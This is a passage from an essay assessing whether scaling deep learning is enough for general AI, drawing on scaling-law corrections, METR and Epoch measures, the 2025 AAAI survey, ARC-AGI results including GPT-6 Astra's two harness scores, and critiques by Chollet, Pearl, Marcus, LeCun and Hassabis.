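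Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of dots in a published chart and found that the formula's reported constants fitted them badly. Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

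The table applies them to Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusions. The last column converts the loss into the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token.

| Model | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla: 70 billion weights, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 | 13.9% |
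| Ten times the weights, same data | 0.037 | 0.075 | 1.929 | 14.5% |
| Ten times the weights and the data | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 | 15.2% |
| Perfect predictor | 0 | 0 | 1.817 | 16.2% |

A tenfold larger model therefore lowers the loss by 0.045, or about 2%. A second tenfold increase would lower it by only 0.020. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the model in the third row takes a hundred times as much computing power to train as the one in the first. According to the loss formula, halving both avoidable losses takes about 7.3 times as many weights and 6.7 times as much text, which requires nearly fifty times the computing power. Halving them again would multiply the computing power by about fifty once more.

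The original constants were fitted to the same experiments and give almost the same gain for a tenfold larger model, 0.046. But they put the loss floor at 1.69 instead of 1.82, which leaves Chinchilla with about 45% more avoidable loss.

Scaling laws have also misled people about what to build. Kaplan and colleagues' results implied that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should be about 3.2 times as large. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the earlier advice to extrapolating from models that had not finished training. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher had only one or two tokens of training text per weight, when about 20 would have been best for the computing power used. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and took about the same computing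 power to train, yet it predicted text better.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that even the 2022 formula, which accurately describes the models used to fit it, makes worse predictions as the gap in computing power between those models and the predicted ones grows. The laws summarise past results, and nobody has derived from them where the trend must end.

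### From better prediction to general ability

A lower loss is good evidence that a model predicts text better, but a model could acquire or lack an important ability without anyone noticing it in the loss. The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a calculation. If a model goes from giving those answers a 10% probability to giving them 90%, it has learned to calculate, but its average loss falls by only about 0.002, a twentieth of the reduction from making Chinchilla ten times larger.

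Chinchilla predicted every part of a large collection of test text better than Gopher did, although its larger training set may have included some of that text. It also averaged 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 89.8% for human experts. But it did worse than Gopher in college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. Some of these tests have only about a hundred questions, so chance may explain part of the difference.

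Overall, though, the MMLU result favours scaling. Chinchilla improved in 51 of the 57 subjects without a new kind of network, mostly because its developers divided the same computing power more sensibly between model size and training data. It also beat the 63.4% that 73 competitive forecasters had predicted for the best model of June 2023, more than a year early.

Other tasks are harder to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing results and found that performance followed a clean linear trend with training loss in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) lists several irregular patterns: some abilities appear abruptly, performance on some tasks worsens as models grow, and on others it falls before recovering. Carefully chosen scoring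 methods remove some but not all of these irregularities.

Loss tracks ability much more closely when researchers keep the training text the same, even across models of different sizes and network designs. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) likewise finds that the choice of training text has the most influence on how a model's training loss carries over to other tests. So two models with equal losses can have different abilities because they learned from different text. This counts against a simple version of the sufficiency view, in which developers need only increase the amount of everything. Someone also has to choose what the model learns from, and the formula doesn't account for differences in text.

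Scaling may improve more than prediction. A network that predicts the last line of a proof well has probably learned something about proofs. But showing that lower loss leads to general ability requires direct tests of what models can do.

### Two measures of progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many such tests. Models rarely take all the same tests, and old tests stop being useful once every new model gets nearly full marks. Epoch AI therefore estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so a good score on a hard test counts for more. The highest score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

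Epoch AI found that the best score on the index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, reaching roughly 15 points a year. From GPT-5 to Astra, it grew at about 16 points a year. One would expect slower growth if scaling had stopped working. However, the index doesn't define a score for human-level AI, so we can't use the growth rate to calculate when AI will reach that level. The index also reflects only the abilities that existing tests measure.

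METR measures time horizons in minutes and hours, which are more familiar units. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to AI systems, and fits a curve relating each system's chance of success to task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which a system's predicted chance of success is 50%. In METR's January 2026 figures, it was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though METR corrected its method in March and lowered recent values by up to a fifth. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours.

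At that point the models' horizons began to exceed what the test can measure. METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos and considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. With these tasks, METR couldn't distinguish a later model with a horizon of 20 hours from one with a horizon of 200. We therefore can't tell from the measured trend whether growth beyond 16 hours has continued, sped up or slowed.

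A 50% success rate is also a low standard for most jobs. In April 2026, just before METR added Mythos, the longest 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours, an eighth of the longest 50% horizon. The shape of METR's curve gives a rough idea of how short tasks would have to be for a system to meet higher standards. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1, so cutting the task length to an eighth quadrupled the odds of success. If that pattern continued, the same system would succeed on 94% of 11-minute tasks (16 to 1) and about 98.5% of 84-second tasks (64 to 1).

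How much this matters depends on the work. A programmer who can test code automatically can run the system twice and keep the version that works. But a five-step job with no way to correct mistakes would succeed only about a third of the time if each step had an 80% chance of success.

Epoch AI's index and METR's curve both show fast progress. Over these years, developers made models larger, chose better training data and changed the training method, and neither measure separates the effects of these changes. To test whether scaling alone is enough, researchers would have to compare models of different sizes built by the same method, but the leading models of 2023 and 2026 were built by different methods.

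### What has changed since 2012

Like AlexNet, a modern language model consists of layers of simple units, and back-propagation adjusts its weights. Five additions account for most of the visible differences between the two.

The transformer, introduced in 2017, changed how a network handles context. For each word, the network calculates how relevant every other available word is. Suppose that for "Python" it gives "language" a score of 3 and "better" a score of 1. Raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total turns these into weights of 88% and 12%. The network mixes information from the two words into its representation of "Python" in those proportions. The most popular earlier language networks processed words one at a time, while a transformer can process a whole training passage at once, so it makes much better use of large numbers of processors.

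Instruction tuning, which became widespread in 2022, makes a text predictor useful to talk to. Before this training, a model might continue "What is the capital of France?" with another quiz question, because quizzes often list one question after another. Developers train the model on examples of good answers. They also ask people to choose between pairs of answers, train a second network to predict those choices, and adjust the model so that its answers score well with that network. This teaches the model a good deal about what people want but adds comparatively little factual knowledge.

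Reinforcement learning on checkable problems goes further, because the model no longer has to copy anyone. For example, the model might attempt a mathematics problem eight times, with a program scoring each right answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. If two answers are right, the average score is 0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the two successful attempts more likely, because those attempts scored 0.75 above average, and makes the tokens in the other six slightly less likely. The model can therefore learn from solutions that no person wrote. But if all eight attempts fail, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing, so it must already be good enough to succeed occasionally. The method also needs a reliable way to check answers, which exists for arithmetic and computer programs but hardly exists for advice to a grieving friend.

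Reasoning for longer at run time lets a model spend more computation on a hard question, which can improve its answer without adding any weights. A transformer does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token it produces, so it can do only limited work on 17 × 24 if it must answer at once. If it first writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, it can add those results to get 408. Reinforcement learning makes longer reasoning more effective by rewarding lines of reasoning that end in correct answers.

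Tools and memory extend a model beyond its own network. The model writes a command, and ordinary software, such as a calculator, a web browser or a proof checker like Lean, carries it out and returns the result to the model's text. Memory often works in a similar way. The system saves notes or earlier reasoning and gives them back to the model later, without changing its weights. Such additions can make a large difference. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, Astra scored 62.7% on one set of unfamiliar games when the test removed its reasoning after every move, and 99.9% when Astra could keep its reasoning.

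### When does a refinement become a new stage?

The events of these fourteen years fit two descriptions. One is that deep learning was enough, since every improvement kept the layered network and back-propagation, and the field never had to return to handwritten rules. The other is that new ideas were needed, since a larger AlexNet could not have held a conversation and a larger GPT-3 would not have practised mathematics by trial and error.

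People differ over what "deep learning" covers. In the broad sense, it means any use of layered networks trained by gradient descent. The claim that scaling it up is enough is then very hard to refute, because almost any future advance will probably use such a network somewhere. In the narrow sense, scaling means training larger networks to predict more text. Developers have already stopped relying on that alone, but this doesn't prove that it would have failed, since they may have found cheaper ways to get the same result.

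A useful criterion should settle cases without relying on either definition. The earlier stages differed mainly in where a program's competence came from. In the Logic Theorist it came from the programmers' heuristics, in MYCIN from doctors' rules, in Jelinek's speech recogniser largely from counts of word sequences, and in AlexNet from features that the network learned from labelled pictures. This suggests two conditions for a new stage:

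- The main source of the system's competence changes.
- Spending the same extra money and computing power on the old method would not have produced a similar result.

The second condition is meant to exclude changes that only save money. It is hard to check, because a company that has found a better method will seldom spend a billion dollars to test the worse one.

| Addition | Where the new competence comes from | A new stage? |
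|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Prediction of data, as before, but more efficiently | No, unless older networks could not have scaled |
| Instruction tuning | Mostly the earlier training, plus people's preferences | No |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with longer reasoning | The model's own successes and failures | The best candidate |
| Tools and memory | Partly outside software and stored notes | Unclear, since the model must still know how to use them |

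Reinforcement learning clearly meets the first condition when most of a model's skill comes from practice, but nobody outside the companies can say with confidence whether it meets the second. If it does, the stage view was right in 2020 that scaled-up text prediction lacked something, and what it lacked was an old idea that connectionists could add in a few years without giving up their core assumptions.

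The criterion also lets the two sides state their disagreement in advance. If a model could learn a new job by doing it and updating its own weights, its competence would come largely from experience after release. That would count as a new stage if larger present-day models could not match it. A longer memory for notes probably would not count as a new stage. If human-level AI arrived through larger models, more practice problems and longer reasoning, without another change in these sources of competence, the sufficiency view would have been right about the methods of 2026.

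### What researchers thought in 2025

The survey that critics of scaling cite most often is in *Future of AI Research* (AAAI, 2025), a report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. A panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and the association surveyed 475 people alongside it. Of these, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment. About a fifth were students.

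In the report, 76% of respondents considered "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Press coverage tended to narrow the question. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* made it about language models in its headline, and TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* made it about adding computing power and data to current models. "Current AI approaches" could also include reinforcement learning, tools and robots. Respondents could also have excluded any improvement they considered more than scaling, so two people with the same expectations might have answered differently.

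The panel said that present systems fall short in long-term planning, continual learning, structured memory of particular events, causal reasoning, and interaction with the physical world. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% of respondents doubted that neural networks alone were enough. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* adds that most wanted a large component of symbolic AI, an older approach.

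That last result has a weaker basis than the headlines suggest. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and slightly over 55% of them, about 260 people, chose reasoning. Of these, it appears, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, which is roughly 160 people, or a third of the whole sample. The 76% may likewise rest on fewer than 475 answers. It is also hard to know what "half" of the techniques would mean. If Claude, a deep network, writes a proof and Lean, a symbolic program, checks it, there is no obvious way to say what percentage each contributed.

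The panel's own text leaves the question more open than the survey does. In the chapter on reasoning, the panel lists as an unanswered question whether AGI-level reasoning needs breakthroughs beyond both language models and traditional symbolic methods. In the chapter on robots and other embodied systems, it writes that researchers may already have "some (or most?)" of the building blocks for human-level performance, and that there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles so far.

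Some panel members objected to the priorities behind scaling. Stuart Russell of Berkeley told *New Scientist*, in remarks quoted by TechSpot, that the vast investments in scaling had always seemed "misplaced" without comparable efforts to understand what was going on. Francesca Rossi, who led the study, says in IBM's *Beyond big models* that researchers should "focus on how intelligence works". Like Pearl's complaint, these objections matter more to someone who wants to understand intelligence than to someone who wants a machine that performs well.

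The survey's respondents also had not seen GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 or Astra, though reasoning models already existed and the report cites one, DeepSeek's R1. The survey is a fair record of informed doubt among mostly academic researchers in early 2025, but it doesn't show how many of them have since changed their minds. In the October 2026 Cybernews poll, a smaller majority, 52.4%, thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, but that poll asked different people a different question.

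Ilya Sutskever is a more surprising doubter, because he helped build AlexNet and was OpenAI's chief scientist during the years when it bet on scaling. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was returning to research, this time with big computers. He did not believe that making everything a hundred times larger would transform what the models could do, and he thought they generalised far worse than people, but he was not predicting that the field would abandon deep learning. By then he ran Safe Superintelligence, which had far less money than OpenAI or Google, so he had a commercial reason to hope that ideas would matter more than size. His experience still gives his judgement more weight than most people's.

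### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Eighteen months after the AAAI report, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Fried, he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and that people might later decide it had arrived with this model. OpenAI made no such formal claim in its launch materials.

When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) responded in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had once attached contractual consequences to AGI, but Brockman said this no longer applied. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly dismissed AGI only days earlier as badly defined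 and, at best, an unimportant marketing phrase.

The definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter is a firmer standard. Astra's published results show progress towards it but don't show that Astra meets it. Business Standard reports that Astra completed 72.6% of tasks on a test of operating a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor completed 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra scored 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows. Showing that Astra outperforms skilled workers would require comparing their scores on the same tasks, and the tests cover only part of the economy. The ARC Prize, which ran the unfamiliar games that Astra nearly mastered, said the result was not proof of AGI because those games are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world.

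Even if Brockman is right, Astra would not show that scaling alone was enough. It was OpenAI's largest training run, but the company also credits advances in reinforcement learning and in the initial training on data. OpenAI also gave other models a significant role in supervising the training for the first time. Hardly any of the AAAI respondents who doubted "current AI approaches" could have said in March 2025 whether they meant to include training supervised in this way.

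## What is deep learning said to lack, and how have those claims fared?

Critics usually say that deep learning lacks one or more of five abilities: learning from a few examples, reasoning about causes, reasoning reliably, understanding the physical world, and learning continually after training. The AAAI panel gave a similar list in 2025. But many of these arguments are older than ChatGPT and were first made about networks that labelled pictures or played a single game.

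These claims also differ in strength. The claim that deep networks can't do something is false as soon as one of them does it, but the weaker claim that they do it worse than people, or need far more help, can stay true long afterwards.

### Learning from a few examples

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and three colleagues argued that people can learn a new concept from a handful of examples, while the deep networks of the time needed far more. They attributed this ability to how much people already know about objects, causes and other minds.

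In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently one learns. If two people reach the same standard at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 50,000, they are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent by this definition, provided neither began with an advantage. *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) summarises him as arguing that much apparent progress in AI came from "buying skill" with data and computing power.

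His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, describe a task with three-by-three grids in which each row contains one grey cell, whose position determines the colour of the whole row. Suppose the examples show that grey on the left gives a red row, grey in the middle a yellow row, and grey on the right a green row. If the grey cells in a new grid are, from top to bottom, on the right, left and middle, the rows of the answer are green, red and yellow.

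The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people solve an average task in about 30 seconds. Chollet thought that scaling would not help much because every task has its own rule, so a system can't recall the answer, and because a handful of examples is far too few to train a network in the usual way.

He was right for five years. The winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20% by searching through combinations of handwritten operations, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports scores below 20% until 2024. Language models did badly even on ConceptARC, a set of similar tasks that other researchers designed to be easy. GPT-4 solved 25% of them and people solved 91%, according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023).

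Two methods changed this in 2024. One was test-time training, in which a network keeps adjusting its weights using the examples in the task it is trying to solve. It reached 53.5% in that year's competition. The other was the reasoning model. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% but needed a great deal of computing power, according to Maginative's *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI*.

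Language models that don't reason before answering still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. Chollet was therefore right that larger text predictors alone would not solve it. But reasoning models are language models with further training, so this result gives little support to his later claim that language models set back progress towards AGI.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used more complicated rules, and people took about five minutes per task. The best entry in that year's competition, which limited computing power, scored 24.03%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The Foundation now believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained their leading models on many tasks like those in the first two versions. A developer could have a model invent and solve such tasks, check the solutions with a program, train the model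 on the correct ones, and repeat this millions of times. The Foundation's evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's private code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although its instructions didn't mention it. This shows that Gemini's training included ARC data, but it doesn't show how much the data helped.

Other work suggests that networks can learn something from modest amounts of data. A basic network learned to match some nouns to pictures from 61 hours of video and speech that Lake and other researchers had recorded with a camera on a toddler's head, Scientific American reported. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports that a small transformer solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1's public test tasks after training on only about a thousand puzzles. The result is self-reported, and Vakde thinks the test is still unsolved for systems that learn from so little. Leading models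 now learn new rules from a few examples, so the complaint about data has shifted to the training they need first, which takes more text than anyone could read.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static tasks with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game unlike any existing video game. The player has to experiment to work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and then win.

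The score rewards learning in few moves. If a typical successful human player needs h moves to complete a level and the system needs a, the system earns (h/a)² for that level. A system that takes 20 moves where people take 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game of five levels weighted from 1 to 5, a system that matched people on the first two levels and then got stuck would score 3/15, or 20%.

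The Foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person would finish all of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of play that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

When the test came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Chollet said at the time that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions, whereas the previous OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%. Chollet set his criterion before he saw the result, so this rise is stronger evidence of progress than most rising scores.

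### Why Astra has two scores

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same private set of games. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes each screen to the model, stores what has happened so far and carries out the model's moves. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for all companies' models and carries forward only the notes the model writes in its visible replies. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories into summaries.

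In July, OpenAI had complained about the standard harness, which threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, a screen takes up 4,096 characters, so the history could hold at most about 42 screens. People need about 50 moves to complete the sixth level of one public game. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead of deleting its oldest messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

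ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores for every setting of reasoning effort, which controls how long Astra thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, more reasoning usually helped a lot, presumably because Astra had to reconstruct its understanding of the game at each move. With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. The bottom row suggests that lost reasoning explains only part of the difference between the two. With reasoning switched off, there should be little private reasoning to keep, yet the adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%, so much of the benefit must come from how it handles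 the history. With the standard harness, Astra also scored higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning, perhaps because it did more of its thinking in visible notes, which the harness carries forward.

The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with other models under the same conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. But the 99.9% score seems more informative about whether a deep learning system can learn an unfamiliar game. People remember their plans between moves, and the adapter gives Astra no information about the games.

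Some harnesses do contain that kind of help. One that researchers designed around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Strands Agents claims that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to nearly perfect. Such a score means little if the games were public, since the Foundation has released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying people's moves.

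With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage on this measure, and it says they no longer have one. People are still much cheaper. The best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each they finished.

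Because the games are private, a system can't have memorised their solutions, but it may have practised on similar games. The games also have fixed rules and definite endings. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that Chollet's tests may measure skill at one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The objection applies less to ARC-AGI-3, because exploring a game is quite different from completing a grid, but a system could master both and still be a poor manager or nurse.

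### Causes

Judea Pearl complains that deep learning only fits curves to data. A system that learns which things occur together may predict well and still be wrong about what would happen if someone intervened.

Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate from 20% to 40% among severely ill patients and from 80% to 90% among mildly ill ones. Doctors give it to 80 of 100 severe patients but only 20 of 100 mild ones. Then 50 of the 100 treated patients recover (32 severe and 18 mild), compared with 68 of the 100 untreated patients (4 severe and 64 mild). A network trained only on treatments and outcomes will correctly predict that treated patients do worse. But it would be a serious mistake to conclude that the drug is harmful, since 65% of all 200 patients would recover if everyone took it and 50% if nobody did.

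Pearl thinks that a machine needs a model of what causes what to cope with situations it has never met. In *The Book of Why*, he compares such a model to a map, which a driver could use instead of a list of turns. The list works until a road is closed. If any of 20 roads might be closed, there are more than a million (2²⁰) combinations of closures, too many to write a list for each. A driver with a map can work out a new route whatever is closed.

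ARC-AGI-3 tests part of this claim, because the player acts and sees the result. Astra's notes described objects, rules and planned moves in a shorthand that it invented as it played. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" when planning to change the lengths of two coloured mechanisms. In a separate trial that let it run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, added programs for fighting and for predicting patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened. These notes and programs look much more like a model of how the game works than a list of moves.

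So a deep network can build a causal model and use it, at least in a small game. Pearl's argument still has force outside such games. Each action in ARC-AGI-3 has a definite effect, and a player can experiment without hurting anyone. A doctor studying hospital records has incomplete data and often isn't allowed to experiment. Astra's success doesn't show how well it would do with such data.

Advocates of symbolic AI can fairly point out that Astra did well by writing explicit rules. But no programmer supplied those rules, so the result counts against the view that explicit reasoning has to be built in by hand.

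### Reliable reasoning

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus listed ten limits of deep learning. One was that a network may give good answers most of the time without ever being fully trustworthy.

Thomas Haigh found a clear example when he gave ChatGPT altered versions of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, one of three doors hides a car and the other two hide goats. The contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat and offers a switch to door 2. The contestant's best choice is to switch.

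To see why, assume that the host always opens an unchosen door with a goat, and picks at random if there are two. The car is equally likely to be behind each of the three doors. If it is behind door 1, he opens door 3 half the time, so this case has a probability of 1/6. If it is behind door 2, he must open door 3, so this case has a probability of 1/3. If it is behind door 3, he cannot open that door. Once he has opened door 3, the car is therefore twice as likely to be behind door 2 as door 1, which makes the probabilities 2/3 and 1/3.

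In one of his versions, Haigh added only that the contestant wants to win a goat. Door 1 hides a goat with probability 2/3 and door 2 with probability 1/3, so the contestant should not switch. ChatGPT advised switching, on the grounds that it gave the best chance of winning the car. In another version, there were only two doors, and the host opened door 2 to reveal a goat. The car had to be behind the contestant's own door, yet ChatGPT still recommended switching. Haigh reported in Communications of the ACM that ChatGPT gave wrong advice on all six of his versions.

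Haigh concluded that ChatGPT was "just faking it", and its answers do look like the standard solution repeated regardless of the question. But the model he tested dates from about 2024. A correct answer from a 2026 model would be weaker evidence than it seems, because Haigh has published the puzzles with explanations, and developers may have trained on them. New variations on less famous puzzles would be a fairer test.

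FrontierMath Tier 4, from Epoch AI, tests reasoning on research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI reports in its launch post for Astra that the model scored 98%, so the test can hardly measure any further improvement.

That figure comes from OpenAI itself, but the Riemann proof, which Lean checked, supports the same conclusion. The claim that deep networks could not manage long, difficult reasoning was wrong, at least for mathematics.

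Mathematics may suit reasoning models unusually well. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that these models do well when their training has covered the field and a program can check their answers exactly. With such a checker, a model that is usually wrong can still be useful. If each independent attempt at a problem has a 10% chance of success, 44 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one correct answer, and the checker identifies it. Without a checker, the user cannot tell which of the 44 answers are correct. The Foundation adds that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of a field in this way. That seems too strong, since a good doctor may reason badly about contract law, but people probably depend on it less than models do.

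Results without a checker are less impressive. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, scores their factual knowledge from −100 to +100, with a penalty for invented answers. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 54, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). If a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, a model could get 54 by answering 77% of questions correctly and 23% wrongly, or by answering 54% correctly and declining the rest, so the score alone doesn't show how far its answers can be relied on.

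Models can also fail a task they have just passed. Beger and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same 400 ARC-AGI-1 tasks twice, with several tests of understanding on each. It passed every test on 185 tasks the first time and 188 the second, but only 146 tasks were in both groups. So on the second run it failed about a fifth of the tasks it had passed on the first. Marcus's complaint about trust still stands, even though the models' best work is far better than what he had seen in 2018.

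### The physical world

LeCun argues that text is a poor way to learn how the world works. He supports this with a comparison between a language model and a child of four, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours:

- Seconds awake: 16,000 × 3,600 = 57.6 million.
- Visual input, at 2 million bytes a second: 57.6 million × 2 million, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes.
- All the text on the internet: about 10¹⁴ bytes.

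A four-year-old has received about as much visual data as there is text on the internet. A person would need about 400,000 years to read that text, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reproduces another version, in which LeCun assumes that each of the two million fibres in the optic nerves carries 10 bytes a second, rather than the one byte implied by 2 million bytes a second. This multiplies the child's total by ten. He also uses a smaller body of text, 10 trillion tokens, which at two bytes each is a fifth of the amount above. The child's total is then about 50 times the text's.

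Measured in words, however, GPT-3 had roughly 8,000 times as much language as a young child. It trained on 500 billion tokens, while Frank (2023) estimates that a child hears at most about 60 million words by the age of five.

LeCun's comparison shows that text is not the only large source of data, and that developers who run short of text could turn to video, but it doesn't show that the child's data is equally informative. At 2 million bytes a second, a child who stares at a blank ceiling for an hour takes in 7.2 billion bytes, the equivalent of 12,000 novels of 600,000 characters each. LeCun answers that a network needs repetitive data to learn by prediction, because it can use one part to predict another. That is reasonable, but it means the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much anyone can learn. Children blind from birth receive none of this visual data, and they still learn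 to speak, reason and find their way around.

As a remedy, he proposes a different kind of prediction. Suppose a network must predict the next frame of a video in which a ball is equally likely to roll left or right. A pixel on the left will be either 1 (ball) or 0 (no ball). If the network predicts 1, its average squared error is 0.5. If it predicts 0.5, the error is only 0.25. It therefore learns to draw a faint ball on both sides, an average of the two possible outcomes that matches neither.

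In LeCun's approach, JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), a network turns a scene into a shorter description that leaves out unpredictable detail, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree, and then predicts the next description rather than the next pixels. Designers have to stop the network from giving every scene the same description, which would make every prediction trivially correct. LeCun is betting $1 billion on this approach, according to The Next Web, so he has a commercial as well as a scientific interest in the argument.

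The scores above don't show whether he is right. ARC-AGI-3 includes simple versions of gravity and collisions, but its games are turn-based so that reflexes and fine control don't matter. A direct test would be to have a robot clear the table in a kitchen it had never seen, and count its mistakes and wasted movements. Excellent results in mathematics and grid games would make success in that kitchen much more likely if the main difficulty is working out what to do, but not if the missing ability is control of a body.

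### Learning after training

Hassabis's complaint that models do not update their underlying knowledge is still broadly accurate, since most deployed language models have fixed weights. However, it is less clear than it was how much this matters.

Astra learned the rules of games it had never seen, using notes and retained reasoning. Its weights don't change, so when a game ends and the notes are gone, Astra is no better at the game than before. Test-time training does change the weights, and teams using it took the top places in the ARC competitions of 2024 and 2025. But it prepares a network for one kind of puzzle over a short period. An employee who learns a job over several years also has to keep older skills, discard outdated information, and notice which lessons apply elsewhere.

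Good notes might be enough for some of this. A new doctor relies on written records for facts about patients, and nobody considers this a failure to learn. Notes are probably worse for skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising that a patient looks unwell. One could test this by giving a model the same job for six months, then comparing it with a fresh copy that has its notes and a fresh copy that doesn't. Fixed weights would matter little if the notes accounted for nearly all the improvement, but Hassabis's complaint would be serious if even the experienced model improved only slightly.

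### Can a model pass without understanding?

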